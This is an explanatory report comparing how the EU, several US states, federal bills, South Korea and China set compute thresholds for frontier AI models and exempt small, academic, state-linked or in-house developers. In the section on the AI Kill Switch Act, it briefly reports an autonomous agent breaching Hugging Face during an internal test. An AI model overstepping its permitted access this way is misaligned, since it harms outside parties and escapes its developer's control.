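# Compute thresholds with exemptions for state-linked or corporate developers

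## How a compute threshold works and what an exemption changes

A compute threshold is the amount of computation used in training an artificial intelligence (AI) model above which the law gives its developer duties such as publishing a safety plan, testing the model for dangerous capabilities or reporting accidents. Training is the process in which computers adjust a model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. The European Union (EU) sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. California, New York and Illinois set theirs at 10^26, ten times as high. Only a handful of models exceed that higher threshold, according to Mondaq's July 2026 legal briefing, *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. California's law is in force and New York's begins on 1 January 2027. The bills before the US Congress had not become law by late November 2026, according to Tam's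 *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

Several of these laws also exempt some developers whose models exceed the threshold. The developer may be a firm with too little revenue, a university doing academic research, a ministry building a model for the armed forces, or a company that never releases its model. An exemption makes a developer's duties depend on something other than the amount of computation.

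### Counting the operations

Compute is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. A FLOP count is the total number of operations, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, likens to the distance a car has travelled rather than its speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100 chip, which at its full rated speed performs 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A developer would need about 530,000 such chip-weeks to reach 10^26 FLOP.

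For language models there is a simple approximation:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Tokens are the word fragments of the training text, and they count again each time the developer runs the same text through. The 6 is approximately the number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The computer then works backwards through the model, using about two operations to find how the error depends on each parameter and two more to carry the error back to the previous layer. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a guide from the makers of the JAX numerical software library, derives the same total from matrix algebra.

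Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, just over the threshold in the three American states. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15 trillion tokens. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) estimates that this took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold but below the American one.

Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a research group that keeps a public database of models, counts only the active parameters, so a very large model can have a relatively low compute total. Laws also differ on whether the total includes later fine-tuning. Outsiders often know neither the number of parameters nor the number of tokens, so they have to estimate compute from the number of chips, the days of use, the chips' rated speed and the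 share of that speed they actually reach, which is typically 30 to 50 per cent in large runs.

Epoch AI allows for an error of a factor of three in either direction, even on the figures it labels "confident". An outside estimate of 1.2 × 10^26 could therefore mean anything from 4 × 10^25 to 3.6 × 10^26, so the developer's own records are needed to settle whether it is over the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that every jurisdiction it compares relies on self-reported figures in the same way, and that none has an independent technical check.

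### Why legislators chose compute

Much of the appeal of a compute threshold is that it works before a model exists. Testing gives the best evidence about a model's dangers, but it has to wait until there is a model to test. A large run costs too much to improvise, so the developer fixes the model's size and data in advance and knows before training starts whether it will pass the threshold. It can then protect the model against theft during training. Compute is also a practical measure, according to European Commission guidelines quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, because it combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples into one figure that developers can estimate without much trouble.

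Training cost also rises with compute. Heim and Koessler estimated that a run of 10^25 operations would cost $7 million and one of 10^26 would cost $70 million, assuming an NVIDIA H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour, a price they call rather optimistic. These figures exclude staff and earlier experiments. Toner and Fist, who ran expert workshops on how to regulate the most advanced AI, point out that a threshold this high automatically leaves out smaller developers, so it already works in effect as a size exemption. A two-person start-up never gets near the threshold, so a further exemption for low revenue would instead help a firm that has the capital for a run of this size but little income yet.

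A fixed threshold reaches poorer developers over time, because the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years, according to an estimate cited by Heim and Koessler. The Illinois briefing reports projections of about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Bertuzzi wrote in April 2026 that tens of models would pass Europe's 10^25 threshold within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). As a threshold covers more developers, more of them will have an arguable case for an exemption.

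The link between compute and capability is the most important and the most disputed. Experiments have established "scaling laws", under which a model's prediction error falls steadily as training compute rises. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested how far this relationship extends to exam-style scores, using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They separated the effect of compute from those of release date and developer. Compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance among the best models, but explained only 32 per cent of the variation across all 809. Even within a single developer's range, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used its compute about 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. On this evidence, compute is a good way to identify frontier models but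 a poor way to compare models well below the frontier.

The correlation has weakened since 2024 because developers learned to get large gains from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after the main run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) roughly estimates that this lets them match earlier performance with about a tenth of the main run's compute. Developers also let models compute for longer while answering, which a training threshold does not count. Ord, an Oxford philosopher, calculates that a hundredfold increase in this answering compute typically improves performance as much as a ten-thousandfold increase in reinforcement learning.

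Compute correlates imperfectly with prediction error, error with capability, and capability with risk, so Heim and Koessler treat the threshold as a first filter. They argue that a developer whose model exceeds it should have to notify the regulator and test the model. The test results should then determine which safeguards the law requires, and precautions that turn out to be unnecessary should lapse. *Beyond Training* (2026) still accepts compute as such a filter but denies that it can govern what happens after training.

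EU law roughly follows this pattern. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, though the developer may contest this, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact warrant it. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a biology model trained with only 10^24 FLOP.

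A full exemption takes effect before any of this can happen. If the filter wrongly picks out a harmless model, the developer loses some time on a notification and some tests, and the regulator can correct the mistake. Wrongly exempting a dangerous model is harder to correct, because the regulator may have no notification or test results. The effect of an exemption therefore depends largely on which duties it removes. California's exemption is partial. A developer above 10^26 operations whose revenue, with its affiliates, does not exceed $500 million must still publish a transparency report and report safety incidents, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). It does not have to publish a full safety framework or send the state regular summaries of its risk assessments.

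### Three grounds for an exemption

An exemption can depend on who the developer is, what the model is for, or whether the developer offers the model to others.

Exemptions for public bodies, universities and small firms depend on who the developer is. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* mentions a more drastic version, in which only a multinational consortium working on AI safety could train above some very high compute ceiling. A regulator can easily check a developer's identity from registers and accounts before training begins. But identity reveals little about the model, and two developers with identical models can end up with different duties.

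Exemptions based on purpose usually cover defence and research. The definition attached to the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, for instance, excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Purpose is a better guide to likely harm than the developer's identity, but it is harder to verify because it depends partly on intention and can change after training. For example, a general-purpose model that an army commissions to summarise intelligence reports could summarise insurance claims just as well.

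Regulators can more easily observe whether a developer offers its model to others, because a release usually leaves a public record. But release comes late, so a rule that waits for it loses the early warning that made compute a useful measure. Internal use can also affect people outside the company. The European Commission treats a model as placed on the market even when the company uses it only internally, if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

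Legislators can combine these grounds. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, written before the legislature enacted its planned amendments, describes a university exemption that depends on who the developer is (an accredited institution), what the work is for (academic research), and whether the model is passed to others (the institution must not later transfer the intellectual property to a commercial entity).

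### What "state-linked" covers

States can be linked to AI developers in several ways, and an exemption for "government" can refer to any of them. Suppose a law exempts only public bodies, and five developers each train the 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP model from the example above.

A laboratory inside a ministry is part of the government, so it is exempt. A state-owned company may also be exempt, depending on whether the drafters defined a public body by its owner or by its legal form. A private firm in which a state fund holds ten per cent is not a public body on any ordinary reading, even if the state has a seat on its board and a strong interest in its success. A contractor is also private, even if the ministry paid for the whole training run and is the only user. The status of a public university is probably the hardest to predict, because countries differ on whether universities belong to the state,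 and a university may qualify separately as a research institution.

If the law instead exempts defence work, the contractor building a model for the army becomes exempt, while the ministry laboratory has to comply if its model is for the tax office.

When a contractor builds a model for a ministry, the duties fall on the "provider", which the Commission defines as whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The ministry is therefore the provider if it releases the model under its own name, and the contractor is the provider if it sells the model under its own brand. This definition does not depend on ownership, but others do. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) explains that an American export rule of 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips bound for large data centres that serve companies with an ultimate parent in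 China or certain other countries. Even a test of the ultimate parent would not normally cover the state fund with a ten per cent stake, because a minority investor is not a parent.

### Three ways to escape

A developer that wants to avoid the duties can stay below the compute threshold, split the work, or move it into an exempt body. The examples of all three use the same 400-billion-parameter model.

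To stay below the threshold, the developer stops training at 40 trillion tokens instead of 50, which brings the total to 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler are not very worried about this, because with the same design and training method, less compute means a less capable model and so, generally, less risk. Their argument is sound when the design and method are fixed, but methods change. *Beyond Training* lists four techniques, from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos, for reaching frontier capabilities under a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute to generate answers. Developers also have commercial reasons to use less training compute. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and that GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, including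 coding.

The developer splits the run by having one subsidiary train the model on the first 25 trillion tokens and a second subsidiary continue training it on the other 25 trillion. Each subsidiary reports 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the split avoids the threshold if the law counts each company's run separately. Toner and Fist compare this to American banking, where a duty to report transactions above $10,000 led many people and businesses to break large transactions into smaller ones.

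To move the work, the company pays a public university to do the full run as a research project, then takes a licence to the finished model. The run still uses 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and nobody has understated that figure, but the duties no longer apply because the developer is now a university. New York's condition on intellectual property seems to be aimed at arrangements like this one, though a condition about transferring rights might not cover a company that takes only a licence.

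*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that some scholars want regulators to also monitor compute use below the threshold, to spot runs that developers have split up or outsourced. This would help against the two subsidiaries. It would also reveal the run at the university, but that run would still be exempt.

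## Which developers current laws and bills leave out

A laboratory that had no revenue last year and has just trained a model with 10^27 FLOP would be at a hundred times the European threshold and ten times the American one. At the chip rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed, the run would have cost about $700 million before staff and earlier experiments, so the laboratory would have wealthy backers. In the EU, it would have to meet all the duties for the most capable models once it released this one. In California, it would have to publish a short report on release and give notice of serious incidents. A draft that two members of the US Congress wrote in June 2026 would have placed no duties on it.

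### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, the duties for models above 10^25 FLOP don't depend on the developer's revenue. The European Union's *Article 2 Scope* (2024), which sets out whom the Act covers, applies to any "provider", a term that includes public authorities and agencies as well as companies and individuals. A ministry that releases a large model under its own name therefore has the same duties as a company. The Act's duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

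The EU AI Act excludes certain kinds of work. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that someone develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market, but it doesn't exclude testing in real-world conditions. The Act also excludes systems with exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, and foreign authorities that use AI systems under police cooperation agreements with the EU. The research exclusion depends on the purpose of the work, so companies qualify on the same terms as universities. Work that qualifies is exempt from the Act, but data protection law and other EU law still apply to it.

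It is unclear whether the EU AI Act covers a model that a company keeps for itself. To be a provider, a company has to place its model on the market, which means making it available on the EU market for the first time. The Act also covers putting an AI system into service for one's own use, but Article 2 and the Act's definitions do not extend this to the underlying model. On a literal reading, a company could train a model with 10^27 FLOP, let only its own staff use it, and never become the provider of a general-purpose model.

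Under the European Commission's broader reading, internal use of a model counts if it is essential to a product for others or affects people's rights. This clearly covers a company that runs an unreleased model behind its customer help line, but it is less clear whether it covers a company whose model writes code and runs experiments for the next model. That company could argue that customers never use the in-house model and that its staff could have built the next product without it, though more slowly. A regulator could answer that a model that wrote most of a product's code was essential to that product.

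The company could also cite Article 2(6), since a model that does only AI research arguably exists for the sole purpose of scientific research. But a general-purpose model can by definition do many other things, and the company would have to show that nobody used it for them.

Article 52 of the Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which can happen before training starts, but Article 2(8) excludes what a developer does before release. The two provisions are consistent if the duty to notify applies only to developers that intend to release their models. On that reading, a developer that plans to keep its model in-house would not have to notify the Commission until it decided to release the model.

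### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same compute and revenue tests to define a "large frontier developer", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's comparison, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The compute used for the developer's model, including later modifications such as fine-tuning, must exceed 10^26 FLOP, and the developer's revenue in the preceding calendar year must exceed $500 million.

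In New York, as in California, a smaller developer must still issue a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, and must report incidents within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. Its transparency report has to give facts such as the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date and the intended uses. Only a large frontier developer has to add its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A smaller developer could apparently comply without mentioning whether it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

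The transparency report is due when a model is released, so a smaller developer that keeps its model in-house has to file only the incident reports. Every three months, a large frontier developer in New York must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it, while a publicly traded one need only list owners of 50 per cent or more. A state fund's 10 per cent stake in a large private developer would therefore appear in the filing, but its stake in a laboratory with little revenue would not, because that laboratory does not have to file.

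New York now defines "large" developers by revenue, but according to Morrison Foerster, it defined them by compute until the 2026 amendment. A laboratory with a very expensive training run and no sales would almost certainly have counted as large under the old definition, but it does not under the new one.

New York fully exempts universities and Empire AI, a state-backed computing consortium. California has no academic exemption, and its $500 million test counts all of a developer's revenue, not just revenue from AI. A Californian university with a large teaching hospital might therefore exceed $500 million because of the hospital's income and count as a large frontier developer after a single training run above 10^26 FLOP.

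The New York law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York State. California's law has no express limit of that kind. Illinois's SB 315, covered in the Mondaq briefing cited earlier, starts from the same 10^26 FLOP threshold as the other two, so a developer cannot avoid the compute test by choosing one of these states over another.

### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

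Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, produced two federal texts in 2026. The earlier one, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, is a discussion draft dated 2 June. It kept the threshold of 10^26 FLOP but also required a developer to have more than $50 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year, counting affiliates, to be a "frontier developer" at all, and more than $500 million to be a large one.

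Under the draft, duties on frontier developers did not apply below $50 million, whatever the size of the training run. The draft would also have overridden state rules for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), so state law might not have filled the gap.

Obernolte and Trahan dropped the lower revenue test in July. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced as H.R. 9925, a frontier developer is any entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP or started to. Revenue and spending then determine how much more it owes. The bill reuses the term "large frontier developer" with different figures from California's, and adds a "very large" tier above it:

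| Tier in the FRONTIER Act | Test over the past 36 months, with affiliates | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Transparency report on release; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | The above, plus a published safety framework, a yearly independent audit, registration and quarterly summaries of risk from internal use |
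| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | All of the above, plus continuing assessment by a licensed outside body, with a report at least every six months |

The yearly audit checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. The licensed body judges whether the framework and the developer's safeguards are good enough, which is harder. Only very large developers have to pay for the licensed body's assessment.

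A developer has to meet both the revenue test and the spending test, so the spending test can only shrink the group that the revenue test selects. It cannot add well-funded developers that have few sales. A company that spends $20 billion on AI and sells nothing stays in the lowest tier.

The figures also classify companies differently from California's. A company that has earned $40 million in each of the past three years and spent $2 billion on AI over the same period would be large under the FRONTIER Act but small in California, and the June draft would not have covered it. A company that earned $600 million last year but has spent only $400 million on AI in three years would be large in California but not under the federal bill. Such a company is possible if a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million.

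The FRONTIER Act responds faster when a company grows. It recalculates the figures on the first day of each month, whereas California, New York and the June draft use the preceding calendar year. A laboratory that starts selling in February and earns $600 million by August does not count as large in California until the following January. Under the FRONTIER Act, if it has also spent $1 billion, it would count as large on the first of the month after its revenue passes $50 million. It would then normally have 90 days to publish a safety framework.

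Over time, changes to the bill's thresholds could only exempt more developers. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds every two years, and could raise them but not lower them. The bill requires this official to consider improvements in algorithms and hardware, but the official could not lower the compute threshold even when those improvements let developers reach a dangerous capability with less compute.

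### In-house models and emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act covers in-house models more explicitly than the EU's law. Its definition of a foundation model includes one "used in interstate or foreign commerce", even if the developer never offers it to anyone. A large developer must explain in its safety framework how it decides whether to use a model internally, and a very large developer's outside assessor must examine internal use. But the Act requires a transparency report only when a developer makes the model available to a third party, so a developer in the lowest tier that keeps its model to itself must file only the incident reports, as in California and New York.

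That developer is still subject to the strongest power in the bill. The Secretary of Commerce could order any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, with renewals. Rep. Lori Trahan's office, in *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), describes this as the only way any federal body could restrict a frontier model on that ground, and lists civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day.

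The exemption leaves the Secretary's emergency power in place but removes most of the information the Secretary would need to use it in time. Large developers would submit quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. A smaller developer with an unreleased model would submit nothing until it had an incident to report, so until then the Secretary could learn of the danger only if a member of the public used the bill's confidential reporting channel.

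A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), would leave out developers that do not offer their systems to others. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill uses a money threshold instead of a FLOP count and covers only systems whose training compute cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The operator must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the prior year. This revenue test is harder to meet than California's because revenue from the company's other products does not count.

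Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began during an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing, so on its face it would not cover such a breach. The FRONTIER Act probably would, if the model exceeded 10^26 FLOP, because it lists loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident and does not require the developer to have released the model.

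### Government developers in the American texts

Both federal texts use "entity" rather than "person" for developers, and neither defines either word. The choice matters because American courts generally presume that "person" in a statute does not include the government. The Supreme Court applied this presumption in 2019, when it held that the US Postal Service was not a "person" entitled to bring certain challenges to a patent. Courts have no equally settled presumption about "entity", so a federal laboratory could be a frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act if a court accepted that it operates in interstate or foreign commerce. It would probably still fall in the lowest tier, because money from Congress is not revenue in the ordinary sense.

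California's SB 53 imposes its duties on a "person" who trains a frontier model, and it does not list public bodies. A government laboratory therefore has a better argument that it is not covered in California than in New York, where the exemption for Empire AI suggests that the legislature thought the law would otherwise apply to a state-backed consortium.

The FRONTIER Act exempts no government developer by name, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the Federal Government," as the June draft's did. For example, a contractor that trains a model for the army is still a frontier developer. It must report the theft of the model's weights or a loss of control, because those incidents do not depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. But its risk assessments could leave out whatever the army lawfully does with the model, and the Secretary could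 not issue an emergency order over that use.

The contractor could also delay publishing its transparency report while the army's use remained confidential for security reasons, as long as it sent the report to the Under Secretary. This concession is narrower than an exemption because a regulator still receives the report. None of these provisions covers the own activities of a state agency, a foreign ministry or a foreign state-owned company, because the exclusion applies only to the US federal government.

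### Where the federal bills stand

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It had not become law by early December. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on 2 December that there was still no comprehensive federal legislation. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

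Trahan is already rewriting the bill. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would require more incident reporting and add disclosure and audits where AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. This would cover some of the in-house work that the present text leaves to the larger tiers. None of the changes Lau and colleagues list concerns the revenue and spending tests.

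As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in transparency, auditing and incident reporting. For this purpose, it defines a developer as any entity that trains or owns an AI model, with no compute threshold or revenue test. The ban would therefore protect many developers on whom the bill itself imposes no duties.

On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A company with $600 million in revenue and modest AI spending would keep its heavier duties in California even though federal law would treat it as small. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

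### South Korea, China and a revoked American order

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, excludes AI that a developer builds and uses solely for national defence or national security. The Act leaves the compute threshold for its safety duties to a decree, and the government's 2025 draft of that decree set it at 10^26 FLOP.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI services have no compute threshold. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. A developer training a model of any size therefore has no obligations under the measures until it offers the model to the public. The exemption covers in-house work by any developer, including state bodies.

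President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report to the US government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### The laboratory with no revenue

The legal duties of the laboratory with a training run of 10^27 FLOP and no revenue depend largely on whether it releases the model. If it does, the EU treats it like any other developer of a model with systemic risk, while California and New York require only the shorter transparency report and incident reports. If it keeps the model in-house, how EU law applies is open to dispute, and the two states require only incident reports.

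The laboratory's classification under the FRONTIER Act depends on its revenue over 36 months, not just last year. It would be large if it had sold a product worth $60 million two years ago and spent $1 billion on AI since, but would stay in the lowest tier if it had never sold anything. A parent company with more than $500 million in revenue would also change the laboratory's classification in California, in New York and under the June draft, because affiliates' revenue counts. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would do so only if the laboratory and its affiliates had together spent at least $1 billion on AI. The AI Kill Switch Act counts only what the operator earned from the system itself, so the parent's other revenue would make no difference.

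The table assumes that the laboratory is a private company with no affiliates, has never had revenue, and does no defence work.

| Law or bill | Threshold and second test | Who is exempt | What an exempt developer still owes | Status in December 2026 | Laboratory with no revenue and 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP; model on the EU market | Research-only and pre-market work; military and security systems; possibly some in-house models | Nothing under the Act; other EU law applies | In force | Full systemic-risk duties on release; disputed if in-house |
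| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP; revenue above $500 million for heavier duties | Smaller developers, in part | Transparency report on release; incident reports within 15 days | In force | Same as other smaller developers |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP; revenue above $500 million for heavier duties | Smaller developers, in part; universities doing academic research and Empire AI, in full | Smaller developers: transparency report on release and incident reports within 72 hours. Universities and Empire AI: nothing | Enacted; begins 1 January 2027 | Same as other smaller developers |
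| Great American AI Act draft | 10^26 FLOP; revenue above $50 million for frontier duties, above $500 million to be large | Developers with revenue of $50 million or less | None of the duties on frontier developers | Discussion draft; its sponsors moved on to the FRONTIER Act | Outside the frontier duties |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | 10^26 FLOP; revenue and AI spending over 36 months for heavier duties | Smaller developers, in part; risk from lawful federal activity | Transparency report on release; incident reports within 72 hours; obedience to emergency orders | Not law; Trahan is rewriting it | Lowest tier |
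| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | Training compute worth over $100 million; at least $500 million earned from the system | In-house systems and those with lower revenue | Nothing under the bill | Not law | Outside the bill |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP in the 2025 draft decree | AI solely for defence or national security | Nothing under the Act | In force | Safety duties if the Act applies to its Korean business |
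| China's 2023 measures | No compute threshold; service to the public in mainland China | Developers that offer no such service | Nothing under the measures | In force | Nothing until it offers a public service there |

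## The case for exempting small firms and universities

Much of the cost of complying with a safety law does not depend on a developer's revenue. Developers have to write a safety framework, run tests, keep records and answer the regulator, and a start-up may need nearly as many hours for this as a company with a hundred times its sales. Suppose, for illustration, that the work costs $2 million a year. That would be 0.04 per cent of revenue for a company with $5 billion in sales and 5 per cent for one with $40 million.

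Supporters of exemptions for small firms base their argument on this difference. California has the fullest record of their reasoning because legislators added a revenue test to SB 53 while the bill was in the Assembly.

### Fixed costs, competition and scarce experts

The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed SB 53 in July 2025, when the bill still covered every developer above 10^26 FLOP. It argued that the bill's safety protocols would "create a heavy administrative burden" for start-ups and take resources away from innovation. The California Chamber of Commerce and allied trade groups warned of "substantial compliance costs". Both groups' letters appear in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53* (16 July 2025).

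Neither letter puts a figure on the cost of compliance, and nor does the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's later analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (11 September 2025). The size of that cost matters because a training run of 10^26 FLOP is already expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that the run alone costs about $70 million. If compliance cost $2 million, it would add about 3 per cent, and a company that had raised the money for the run could probably raise that too. If it cost $20 million, it would add almost 30 per cent and might stop a small company from training the model.

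The argument gets stronger as computing gets cheaper. If the price keeps halving every two years, the same run will cost about $17.5 million in four years. A revenue test would exempt the smaller companies that could then afford the run, even if the legislature never updated the compute threshold.

Supporters also argue that a uniform rule would protect the companies that already lead the market. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote to the committee that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and other frontier companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, already follow. Those companies have already paid for their safety programmes, whereas a newcomer would still have to build one. The committee had its own reason to want newcomers. It noted that a few large companies dominate the market for frontier models, so a flaw in one widely used model could disrupt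 much of health care or finance at once.

Transformer's autumn 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes the competition argument against requiring every developer to test every new model for dangerous capabilities. It argues that the expense would be "a death knell for many startups" and would entrench the largest companies. Its remedy is a compute threshold, which confines testing to developers that can afford it. The article therefore supports a size limit based on compute but gives no reason to add a second one based on revenue.

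Expertise is scarce as well. The July amendments to SB 53 would have postponed compulsory audits until 2030 because the committee thought the new profession of AI auditor needed time to grow. If a regulator has only a few people who can judge safety frameworks, reviewing one from a minor developer delays the review of one from a market leader. This argument is weak while only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP, since exempting one or two developers saves the regulator little work. It would be much stronger if the projection of more than 200 such models by 2030 proved right.

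### How California's revenue test reached $500 million

SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training, undergo outside audits and be able to shut a model down. Its coverage depended on a model's training compute and training cost. One of Newsom's objections was that the bill might curtail innovation. He then convened a Working Group of academic and policy experts, which reported in June 2025, and Senator Scott Wiener based SB 53 on its recommendations.

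Wiener's July text had no revenue test. According to its findings, only "highly resourced developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars" would reach the 10^26 FLOP threshold, and one of the bill's sponsors told the committee that the bill would not burden smaller companies. The committee nevertheless proposed a second test, annual revenue above $100 million, to avoid "over-burdening smaller startups", and Wiener accepted it. The committee also cited the Working Group's view that compute alone is an imperfect way to decide whom to regulate, although the Working Group had also cautioned against thresholds based on developer size.

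The $100 million figure came from Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, which offered, as examples, a cutoff of about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. The committee adopted only the revenue cutoff, so its version did not cover a laboratory with wealthy investors and no sales.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the full Assembly, records that the figure was $500 million by 2 September. The committee's stated reason for this and the other late changes was "to address opposition concerns", but it did not explain why it chose $500 million. Wiener testified that he had worked on the late amendments with interested parties "including the administration", according to a CalMatters hearing transcript. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports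 that his communications director listed the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics as participants. Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties With AI Bill*, citing Politico, attributes the lighter duties below $500 million partly to pressure from the technology industry. The industry was divided, though, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still objected in September to any test based on a developer's size.

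The committee's two analyses show how much else changed over the summer:

| Provision | After the July amendments | September version |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue test | $100 million, the developer alone | $500 million, with affiliates |
| Duties below the test | None | Short transparency report and incident reports |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Changing the definitions | Attorney General, by regulation | Department of Technology recommends; Legislature decides |
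| Highest civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Published | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |

Most of these changes did nothing for start-ups. The audits, for example, would have applied only to developers above the revenue test, so dropping them helped the larger companies. The September version also gave some duties to developers that the July version would have exempted entirely, so a company with a frontier model and $50 million in revenue now has to file reports. The companies that gained most from the higher figure were those with revenue between $100 million and $500 million, which moved from the full set of duties to the short one.

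The Senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8, and it became law on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

### Carve-outs, tiers and regular updates

Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) had recommended something like this structure in April, in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*. They work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, and commented on the Working Group's draft in their own names. They argue that legislators too often fight over the compute figure when their real worry is how the law will affect one kind of developer. They recommend using compute as a first filter and dealing with that kind of developer separately.

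Supporters of exempting small firms and universities propose several ways to do it. A carve-out removes a group from the law altogether, while a tiered law gives the group fewer or lighter duties. A legislature can also let developers apply for an exemption, for instance after people have used a model for months without it contributing to the risk that the law addresses. The legislature can then choose who rules on applications, what evidence developers must provide and when an exemption expires.

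SB 53's revenue test does not require a developer to show anything about its model. An application process could require a start-up to submit test results and renew its exemption every year. That would follow the risk more closely, but would bring back some of the expense that supporters want to spare start-ups.

Weil and colleagues list small businesses among the common carve-outs but don't claim that a law should always exempt them. They worry less about harm to innovation in frontier model development, where a few large developers receive large and stable investment, than in fields such as health care, where many start-ups are trying to use AI. SB 53 regulates frontier model development, so their comments support tiers in general more than this revenue test.

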